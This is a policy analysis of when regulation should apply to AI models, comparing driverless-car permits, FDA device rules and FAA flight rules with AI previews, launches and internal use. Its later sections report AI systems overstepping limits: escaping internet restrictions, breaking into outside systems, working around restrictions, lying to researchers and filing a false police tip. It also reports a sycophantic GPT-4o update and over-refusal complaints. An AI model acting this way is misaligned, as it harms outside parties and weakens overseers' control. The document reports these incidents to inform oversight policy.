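In California, a company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines deployment as operating on public roads outside a testing program and doesn't mention fares. In practice, though, the permit is tied to charging fares. When it issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo in September 2021, California DMV (2021) explained that a testing permit limits what a company can charge the public, while a deployment permit lets it offer a commercial service.

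The CPUC has let companies give free rides in test vehicles since 2018, and it created a program for paid rides in 2020. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024) sets out four combinations:

| Safety driver in the car | Fares | DMV permit | Passenger safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Testing | Not required |
| No | No | Driverless testing | Submitted for information only |
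| Yes | Yes | Deployment | Not required |
| No | Yes | Deployment | Needs the CPUC's approval after public comment |

All four require a carrier permit, $5 million of insurance and at least 30 days of operation on California roads under the relevant DMV permit. State law defines a carrier as someone who transports people "for compensation" (Baker, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*), but the CPUC also requires the permit for free public rides.

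A company needs a passenger safety plan to offer free driverless rides, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves or rejects the plan only when the company wants to collect fares. The plan explains how the company will help people find the right car, respond to a hostile person outside it, answer calls for help and serve passengers with disabilities. Passengers are no safer in a free car, so the difference is hard to justify by the risk to each passenger. It makes more sense if free pilots stay small and fares allow a service to grow.

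The CPUC's approval also doesn't repeat the DMV's work. In November 2025, the DMV let Waymo expand into more of California and use a new vehicle. Waymo sent the CPUC an updated safety plan in January 2026, and the CPUC approved it on August 14. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to a power outage in San Francisco the previous December. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff rejected the protest partly because road safety is the DMV's responsibility, but asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about protecting riders during major disruptions.

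For years, companies had to report less to California's DMV once they moved to commercial service. SFMTA's *Summary of Regulatory Authority Over Automated Driving in California* (2023), a fact sheet from San Francisco's transport agency, explains that testing permits required reports of every crash and every "disengagement", when a car leaves automated mode, but deployment permits required neither. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collected quarterly data on passenger services, but Cruise and Waymo had asked it to keep most of their data confidential.

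California's DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy an ordinary driverless car, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy trucks, each stage requires 500,000 miles. To add a new area, vehicle model or time of day later, the company needs the DMV's approval again, generally after another 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car.

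The mileage alone is weak evidence of how often a system would kill people. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so even a system a hundred times as deadly would have an 89% chance of completing 100,000 miles without killing anyone. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. It must cover the vehicle's hardware and operation, cybersecurity, and the risks of machine learning. The law firm Covington notes that the DMV will assess the substance of each safety case and may bring in outside experts. The DMV can approve deployment only if the company's testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk, a term the rules don't define.

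The 2026 rules also changed what companies report. The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they included routine and precautionary takeovers and, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles traveled, with some differences between permits. The DMV expects to learn from the new data what happens during deployment as well as testing, which would close much of the old gap.

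Federal regulators have distinguished more sharply between free and paid rides for Zoox, an Amazon company whose taxi has no steering wheel or pedals and therefore needs an exemption from federal vehicle standards. An exemption in August 2025 let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle on public roads. Zoox could offer the public rides in parts of San Francisco and Las Vegas but could not charge for them, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). A second exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), effective July 31, 2026, allows paid rides for two years. Smart Cities Dive reports that this exemption comes with enhanced oversight and a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. The limit addresses exposure more directly than the restriction on fares did, because it restricts how many of these vehicles other road users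 can encounter.

### The Cruise suspension

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had tested cars without drivers in California since 2020. In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave it the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides. According to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*, the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour and never in heavy rain or fog.

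On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise also lost its right to charge for driverless rides, because the CPUC's permit depends on the DMV's.

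The sequence doesn't show that charging caused the crash. Cruise had been allowed to collect fares for more than a year. After the collision, the software mistakenly responded to a woman under the car by pulling over, which could also have happened on a free ride. The August approval allowed a larger service, which could have led to more crashes, but one crash can't show whether it did.

The suspension also applied to free driverless testing, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The DMV was worried about cars without a human at the wheel, and it had the power to stop them whether or not passengers were paying.

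A more serious problem was that Cruise did not tell regulators everything it knew about the crash. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play regulators a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. Requiring approval at the point of sale would not have revealed what Cruise omitted after the crash.

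### Medical devices before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers can sell most low-risk devices, such as bandages, without review. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most high-risk devices, such as heart valves, need approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Commercialization triggers these reviews, because a company must complete them before commercial distribution, which generally means holding or offering a device for sale.

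But the evidence usually has to come from patients, and oversight of those studies starts earlier. If an experimental device poses a significant risk, the company needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before the first patient receives it. A less risky study generally needs only the ethics board's permission. Patients normally have to give informed consent in either case.

A company can charge for a device during a study without commercializing it. The FDA's rules on investigational devices cap the price at the cost of manufacture, research, development and handling. If a heart pump costs $20,000 to make and handle, and its share of the research costs is $10,000, the company could charge up to $30,000. A company that needs the FDA's permission to run the study must state its price in the application and explain why the sale isn't commercialization.

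The medical device definition of commercial use would work badly for AI. Leading developers spend so much on research that one could sign up millions of subscribers without recovering its costs, so it might never count as commercial.

Other limits in the rules would be more useful. A company may not promote or test-market an investigational device, claim that it is safe or effective for the purpose under study, or unduly prolong the study. The last limit stops a company from avoiding approval by keeping a product "experimental" for years while patients go on using it.

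A company can sell a diagnostic product without FDA review while the product is still in the laboratory phase, if its label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A university can then buy materials to study a new genetic marker before anyone has proved that the marker helps doctors.

The FDA has found companies using the "research use only" label on products meant for other purposes. In a June 2010 letter to Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA, it objected to sales of a gene chip labeled for research. The FDA said Illumina was knowingly supplying the chip to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics, which sold genetic health tests to consumers. The agency's 2013 guidance, *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only or Investigational Use Only*, reported that such products had been used to diagnose patients without proof that they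 worked, and warned that false results could lead to serious harm.

Under the guidance, the FDA considers not only a product's label but also how the company markets it, whom it sells to and what technical help it gives. A company that helps a hospital laboratory validate a test for patients will struggle to argue that it meant the test for research. In a 2011 draft, the FDA also told companies to stop selling to laboratories they knew were using research products on patients, but it dropped this from the final version. The Illumina letter and the guidance show that misuse happened, but not how common it is. AI companies also label some of their releases as research, and a regulator could likewise check those labels against the companies' marketing, customers and technical help.

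### Proposals for FDA-style approval of AI

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, proposed adapting the FDA's system to AI. The report compares the most advanced general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk devices. Developers would have to pass approval gates, where they, not the regulator, would carry the burden of proof. Oversight would continue after release, and industry fees could help pay for it, as they do at the FDA.

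The FDA's oversight of medical devices begins before commercialization, which is partly why it works as well as it does. By the time a company applies to market a heart valve, the agency has usually seen the plan for the human trial and had a chance to stop it. An AI regulator that first saw a model just before launch would have had no such early review or chance to intervene.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether approval regulation would suit frontier models. They define it as requiring experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They find several reasons why simply copying the FDA's approach would fit poorly.

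Product approval is hard to apply to AI partly because the product is hard to define. A pill has the same ingredients in every pharmacy, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and customers can build their own systems on it. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes needs a new approval. California's driverless car rules partly address this problem by listing the changes that require an amended permit. A similar list for AI might include more training, access to new tools, or permission to act without human review. It would need frequent updates, and if it were too broad, ordinary software changes could overwhelm the regulator.

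Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harm. A drug trial can estimate how often a pill damages the liver by comparing patients who took it with patients who didn't. Nobody can run a trial that measures how often an AI model will help someone attack a power grid. Tests can show whether the model has relevant skills, but the probability of an attack also depends on who gets access to the model and how well defenders protect the grid.

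Harm from an AI model can also spread more widely than harm from a dangerous drug, which mostly affects the people who take it, because a stolen or published model can be copied without limit. Responsibility is divided among the developer, the cloud provider, the company that builds a product on the model and the final user. Each may control part of the risk, so approving the developer's model can't establish that every later use is safe.

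These objections apply more strongly to a single approval meant to certify a model for all purposes than to a narrower license, such as one that requires secure storage of weights and specified tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Carpenter and Ezell themselves do not rule out requiring approval later, after governments have learned from other forms of AI regulation and testing has improved.

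### What counts as payment for a flight

Someone with a US private pilot's license can take friends flying but generally may not fly for "compensation or hire". A commercial license usually requires at least 250 hours of flying, compared with 40 for a private one. A company that offers flights to the public normally also needs an air carrier certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which brings stricter rules on training and maintenance. As with reactors, basic safety requirements apply whether or not the use is commercial, so even an unpaid pilot needs a license and an aircraft certified as fit to fly.

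Private pilots can share only the costs of fuel, oil, airport fees and aircraft rental with passengers, and must pay at least an equal share. If a pilot and three friends take a trip that costs $400, the pilot must pay at least $100.

The FAA interprets compensation broadly, as anything of value, whether or not the pilot makes a profit. If a friend pays for all the fuel, for instance, the pilot gets free flying hours, which are valuable to anyone working towards a commercial license. The FAA has also treated goodwill that might lead to future business as compensation.

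Flytenow, a start-up, ran a website where private pilots posted trips they were planning and strangers could join them for a share of the cost. In 2014 the FAA told the company that these pilots would be offering transport to the public and would need the same kind of certification as a charter airline. Flytenow sued, arguing that pilots who only shared expenses received no compensation. In December 2015, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the FAA in *Flytenow v. FAA*. It held that shared expenses are compensation, which the rules let private pilots accept in some circumstances, but not when they offer flights to the general public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2017, and Flytenow had to abandon the service.

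A pilot could legally accept $100 each from friends for a flight, but not from strangers found through a website, even in the same aircraft. The FAA's reason is somewhat persuasive, since friends may know whether the pilot is careful, while strangers are likely to assume that someone has checked. But that reason depends on how the pilot found the passengers, not how much they pay.

An AI law triggered by "compensation" would face the same dispute. A developer that releases a free research preview may receive users' data, publicity and reports of faults, all of which have value. A definition as broad as the FAA's would count almost any company's free release as paid, while one that covered only money would let a company avoid the trigger by giving its model away and profiting in another way. The EU's test of supply in the course of a commercial activity avoids much of this problem because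 no one has to identify a payment.

### What AI rules could borrow

The older regimes support adding to existing duties when a technology is commercialized, but give little support for waiting until then to start oversight. A research reactor has a license before it sells any isotopes, and California's DMV can stop a driverless car that has never carried a paying passenger. In the United States, however, a developer can often train a frontier model and use it internally without anyone's permission. If legislators only added a review at first sale, they would leave out the oversight that these older regimes apply before commercial use.

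The additional duties also work best when they concern customers. The CPUC asks how a taxi company will protect passengers and leaves the DMV to judge how well the car drives. Equivalent rules for AI might cover children's accounts, complaints, or notice before a company withdraws a service that hospitals depend on. A developer could reasonably take on these duties when it starts selling or opens a free service to the public. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons would fit better at the earlier stage.

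Safety cases and staged testing could also transfer to AI, although AI has no good equivalent of a test mile. A driverless taxi's first thousand miles in San Francisco are some evidence of how it will drive the next thousand there, but a thousand harmless conversations are much weaker evidence of what a model will do for a determined attacker or when it controls a company's servers. An AI safety case would have to rely more on deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

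The older regimes also depend on physical limits that AI often lacks. A reactor stays in its building, and the DMV can restrict a driverless taxi fleet to certain streets, reduce its size or take it off the road. A regulator could impose similar limits on a model that runs on its developer's servers by capping the number of users or ordering a shutdown. No regulator can recall published weights, so a review of an open model has to come before its release, even if the developer never intends to charge for it.

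## Research previews and product launches at AI companies

AI companies choose the labels on their own releases, much as makers of laboratory products choose to label theirs "research use only". A new model typically goes through four stages. Employees use it first, then selected partners or testers. The company then opens it more widely as a preview, and finally declares it generally available. Companies often skip a stage, or have a model at two stages at once.

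In ordinary software, companies use a preview label to show customers how far to rely on a product that may change without much notice, come with little support, or be withdrawn. An AI developer can have good reasons to give the same warning, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

### From ChatGPT to previews that charge

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. It said it wanted user feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and it listed some known faults, such as plausible but wrong answers. It did not publish a detailed account of its safety tests. A million people signed up within five days. OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription on February 1, 2023. It kept the preview label on the free version for months afterwards, so it was running a research preview and a paid product under the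 same name.

Companies charged for some later previews from the start. In February 2025 OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 as a research preview, first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. The model was still labeled a preview when OpenAI withdrew it from developers that July, so a duty triggered by general availability would never have applied to developer access. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer, as a research preview for subscribers to its most expensive individual plans.

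### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, under the label "experimental". Anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model and how its developer tested it (some companies call this a system card).

In July 2023, Google had pledged to the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant public releases of models more powerful than the current frontier. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement called the new model state-of-the-art on many benchmarks, which put it within the pledge. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google also agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessments.

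On April 2 a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental. If both statements were accurate, Google had tested the model and cited its experimental status as the reason for not publishing the results.

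Google began selling developers access to a preview version on April 4. It published the first model card on April 16, 22 days after the model's initial release. The six-page card didn't mention outside testing. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, says that an update on April 28 added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. In May Google said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the model, and it published a longer report in June.

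The public had the model for 22 days without a model card. A duty to publish the card at the first sale would have permitted ten of those days, since the first sale came ten days after the public got the model. A duty triggered by general availability would have permitted all 22, since it would not have applied until June 17, after 12 weeks of public use.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the lawmakers asked the company to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other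 outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The reply answers the charge that nobody outside Google had tested the model, but not the complaint about late publication. PauseAI says Google violated only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, since the company may well have made the assessment. The group has a stronger case on the promise to explain the role of governments, because Google had declined to answer direct questions about it in April.

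Google's practice had changed by November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. It published a model card the same day, along with a separate report on severe risks, and named the UK AI Security Institute and several private firms among the outside testers. Developers still paid to use the model as a preview, but at least for that launch, Google no longer treated the preview label as a reason to delay publishing safety information.

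### Limited release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model's ability to find software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. It gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups were to find and repair flaws before criminals had similar tools.

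It isn't clear when, or whether, the partners began to pay. With Anthropic's credits, a partner might use the model for months before receiving a bill. If a law imposed duties at the first payment, they could begin when one partner used up its credits, a date outsiders would have no way to know.

Although the public couldn't use the model, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages on the day it announced the model, along with a report on the risk that the model would act against the company's intentions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to anyone but at first had no such document.

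A company can also release a model broadly while restricting some of its functions. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially reserve the strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

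Several releases show how little the label or the price reveals about when a company publishes its safety findings:

| Release | Label | Price at launch | Safety document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Research preview | Free | No system card |
| Deep research, February 2025 | None | Part of a $200 monthly subscription | Weeks later |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Research preview | Part of a $200 monthly subscription | Same day |
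| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Experimental | Free | 22 days later |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | Paid | None planned |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Preview for developers | Paid for developers | Same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Gated research preview | Paid, with credits | Same day |

OpenAI sold deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, for weeks before publishing a system card. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company promised to keep publishing its findings on severe risks "with each frontier model release". Soon afterward, it said GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". That is a more relevant excuse than a preview label, since a weaker model may add little to the danger from systems already available, but it left OpenAI to decide whether its own promise applied.

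### What company policies require at each stage

OpenAI published its most detailed account of these stages, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, 2026. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both its behavior and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI strengthened its requirements after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

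| Stage | Who uses the model | Checks on entering the stage | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | None listed | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Tests of the model's behavior and of how easily OpenAI can monitor it | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organizations | More safety tests, a published system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

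When a model moves from an isolated research environment to staff use, it may gain access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before deciding on a public release, the company also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use.

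These reviews do not depend on whether users pay. OpenAI classifies a deployment as external or internal by who can use the model, so a free preview counts as external. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with California and EU law, also requires evaluations before deployment. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk.

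Two other developers, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, assess risk at somewhat different points, and neither waits for a first sale. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's policy has called for a safety case before an external launch once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and in some cases before large-scale internal use. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to rely more on risk reports, which it publishes every few months and which also cover the periods between launches.

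All these reviews share the weakness that the company runs them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders reject them, under the oversight of a board committee. A company can also rewrite its policy, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI was doing in August 2026. Those changes seem to have made the rules stricter, but later changes could relax them, except where a law sets a minimum.

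### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's reviews can stop a launch. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at tasks done without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

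OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch is good evidence that commercial plans don't always prevail. It probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale earlier the same month. Outsiders can't tell from one canceled launch whether the standard for release is strict enough, because they don't know how many other models narrowly met it.

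A law that required a review only at the first sale would not have applied in this case, because OpenAI found the problems and canceled the launch before the model had any customers. Canceling a launch also leaves open what a company may do with the model internally, where some of the reported behavior would be just as worrying.

### Government holds on releases

If ARI is right that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases, American developers already face an unwritten approval stage. The best-documented intervention, however, stopped models already on sale. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

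The US ordered Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the launch. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, attributes the order to a disputed "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic called the action disproportionate. The administration had lifted the restrictions by July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

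*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the models. The order's odd form comes from American export law, which can treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if both parties are in the United States. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities has few ways to comply except to shut the service down for everyone.

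Export controls can apply to a free preview as easily as to a paid product, because an export doesn't require a sale. But they are a poor substitute for a safety review. They are meant to control who abroad gets a technology, and an order restricted to foreigners would do little about an American who used the same jailbreak. Anthropic also had to withdraw products that customers had started to use, which is more disruptive than a decision made before launch.

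### What early release can teach

OpenAI presented ChatGPT in 2022 as a step in "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them. The case for this practice has some force because laboratory tests miss things. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. The company adds that monitoring after release may deal with large-scale manipulation better than testing beforehand.

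A simple calculation supports running a preview but limiting its size. Suppose a fault appears at random in one of every 100,000 conversations, and each user has ten conversations. With 1,000 testers, the chance that the fault appears at all is about 10%. With 50,000 people, it is over 99%, and the developer should expect about five cases. Ten million people would produce about 1,000 cases, but the developer would learn little from most of them that the first few had not shown.

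A research preview also reveals faults only if someone notices and reports them. A criminal who finds a dangerous use for a model will keep quiet about it, and a person who receives bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. Developers therefore learn more from a preview about common, visible faults than about rare and deliberate misuse.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. The launch revealed a problem that the tests had missed, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time, far more than OpenAI needed to discover the problem.

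Companies can also learn that they have been too cautious. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced new versions of Fable and Mythos after customers complained about how often the originals refused legitimate requests. Axios reports that the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. If the original filters mostly blocked nurses and students, the change was useful. But paying customers are much more likely to report refusals than attacks that a filter prevented, so their feedback tends to favor looser safeguards.

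Competition also pushes developers towards early release. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but held it back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told Wired, in an interview quoted by Transformer, that the decision was probably right but "costly to us", and that the company could not keep waiting while competitors released more capable models. If a duty applied to every developer at the same stage, a company that finished its safety work before a preview would not lose ground to one that skipped it.

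The main objection to early release is that the public becomes part of the experiment without the protection that research subjects normally get. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and "look into the safety aspects later". In its coverage of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Transformer added that rival developers had recently warned that their own models might soon help people build biological weapons. Users of Gemini, a supposedly better model, had no way to tell whether Google had checked it for this risk.

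Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* that the delay before release, when a company's staff can use a model the public can't, makes AI development less transparent. He proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This rule would let outsiders see what the companies are working with. It would also give a developer a strong reason to release a model it considered unsafe, because otherwise its own researchers couldn't use it. Requiring companies to disclose internal models would provide much of the same transparency without that incentive.

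Developers learn from users during previews, which is a reason to allow previews but not to exempt them from duties a developer can meet before release. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so it could have published the results on March 25 without losing any user feedback. But a developer can't report on how people actually use a model until after the preview begins.

### The preview label under California law

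The defense that Google used in 2025 would be hard to use under SB 53, because the law's definition of deployment has no exception for releases labeled "experimental" or "preview". If Google released a new frontier model to the public today, it would have to publish its transparency report by the end of that day. A 22-day delay could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

The exclusion for access given mainly for development or evaluation clearly covers a laboratory that hires specialists to look for dangerous abilities. A company might argue that it also covers a research preview, since OpenAI said in 2022 that it released ChatGPT to learn from feedback. The argument is weak for a service open to everyone. Most people used ChatGPT to write letters or computer code, and almost every software company collects feedback, so the duty would have little effect if the exclusion were that broad.

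Restricted previews are harder to classify. The partners in the Mythos program used the model to look for flaws in their own software, which is ordinary use, even if they also told Anthropic how well it worked. Another developer might give a model to 50 companies and ask each for a monthly evaluation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the classification depends on the developer's purpose or the users' purpose, or how to weigh two purposes against each other. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

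Payment could serve as evidence that a release is a product without itself triggering heavier oversight. Companies usually pay evaluators for their work, so if the testers are paying the developer, they are probably getting something useful from the model. Free access is much weaker evidence that a release is research, because a developer may give a product away to attract customers. A regulator would also want to know how many people have access, whether they have agreed to test anything, and whether they use the results in their business.

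The law also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. A developer that only removes the word "preview" and starts charging does not need a new report, but one that adds major new abilities may, even if the model keeps the preview label.

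## AI systems used inside the company before any sale

The company in the first example finished its model in January and began charging for it in September, so a duty triggered by the first sale would not have applied for the first eight months. For about three of those months, only the company's engineers used the model. In that time it could have written much of the company's code, run experiments and, with a network connection, acted on other people's computers.

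AI companies already rely on their own models for such work. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026, and said that month in *Research acceleration* that it had met this goal. Pistillo quotes an estimate from METR, which tests AI systems, that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

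The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the public one. Developers often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems may also be able to change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. But the company knows who its employees are, so anonymous criminals are less of a threat.

### Incidents in 2026

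In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model was not on sale. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It then ended internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

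The July break-in at Hugging Face also involved an unreleased OpenAI model, according to eWeek. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and introducing new monitoring tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation.

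Meta disclosed a similar case in August. A model it was still developing had hacked another organization's system after an outside testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

In an Australian case, it is less clear whether the model was on sale. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians had the same interest in prompt notice whether or not OpenAI was selling the model.

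Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

At least one of Anthropic's incidents involved a model it was already selling. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, on sale since October 2025, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. A first-sale trigger would already have applied to that model, but it would have helped only if the resulting duties also covered Anthropic's own use.

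Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies, so nobody outside can tell how common they are. The known damage was far below the level that US laws define as catastrophic. But the incidents show that a model can affect people outside the company before it has any customers.

### Three gaps in regulation

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that let internal systems escape oversight. The gaps are in a law's scope, the timing of assessments, and what regulators can see.

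The problem of scope arises when a law doesn't make clear whether it covers internal use, or when its key provision leaves internal use out. Kwon and Casper's example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation program, and would forbid them to deploy a system if they didn't comply. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that ignored the program could still use its system internally without breaking that ban.

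Companies tend to assess AI systems at a fixed point, usually before a release. This is a problem for internal systems, which may have no release date and no fixed version. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may have very different abilities, although no single change was large enough for the company to count as material.

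OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Longer tasks exposed the failures without any change to the model, so one round of tests can be inadequate even for a fixed version.

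The remaining gap is that regulators may not know these systems exist. The Senate bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. Without user reports or press coverage to alert them, they may also lack the information they need to establish that they have the power to make such a demand.

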